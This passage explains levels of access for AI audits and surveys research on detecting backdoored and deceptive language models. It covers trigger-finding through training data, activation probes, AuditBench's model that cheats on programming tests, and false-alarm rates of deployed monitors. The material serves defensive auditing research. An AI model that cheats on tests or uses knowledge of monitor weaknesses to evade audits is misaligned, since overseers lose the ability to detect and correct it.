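Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | inputs and outputs |
| Grey-box | some internal information, such as output probabilities or activations |
| White-box | everything inside the model, including weights and gradients, and the ability to train it further |
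| Outside-the-box | information about its development, such as training data, code and the developer's own tests |

A black-box auditor can't test every input, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search efficiently for inputs that cause harmful behaviour, or train the model further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show.

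An auditor with outside-the-box access, such as access to the training data, can sometimes avoid searching for a backdoor's trigger by querying the model. If someone planted the backdoor through the training data, she may find the examples that contain the trigger by reading the data, and then confirm the trigger with a few queries. Reading the data would not help against an attacker who changed the weights directly.

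Developers may worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy its weights.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that black-box methods cannot reach knowledge that a model has but does not express. In AuditBench's experiments, though, unusual prompts often made the models express such knowledge. The experiments also show that white-box access alone is not enough. In one case, an analysis of activations pointed to programming problems, which was directly relevant to a model that cheats on programming tests, but the auditor still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. These results do not refute the argument for white-box tools, because AuditBench compared particular tools used by one automated auditor.

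White-box tools can be very accurate when the behaviour is already known. *LLM Forensics* (Inria, 2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The models' internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so turning them off might not remove the backdoor.

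Srivastava also gives a sample bound for white-box auditing, but the auditor's main advantage there is having samples from real use, rather than access to the model's internals. She also has a probe that detects the trigger from those internals. If the probe catches 95% of triggers and has a 5% false alarm rate, the theorem's bound is about 48,700 samples to estimate the average loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If she can score the model's outputs on samples from real use, 738 are enough without the probe.

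A probe can also run on every request while the model is in use, including requests that contain the trigger. False alarms then become the main problem. At a billion uses a day, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about ten million false alarms a day. Even if the model failed 300,000 times a day and the probe detected every failure, about 97% of its alarms would be false.
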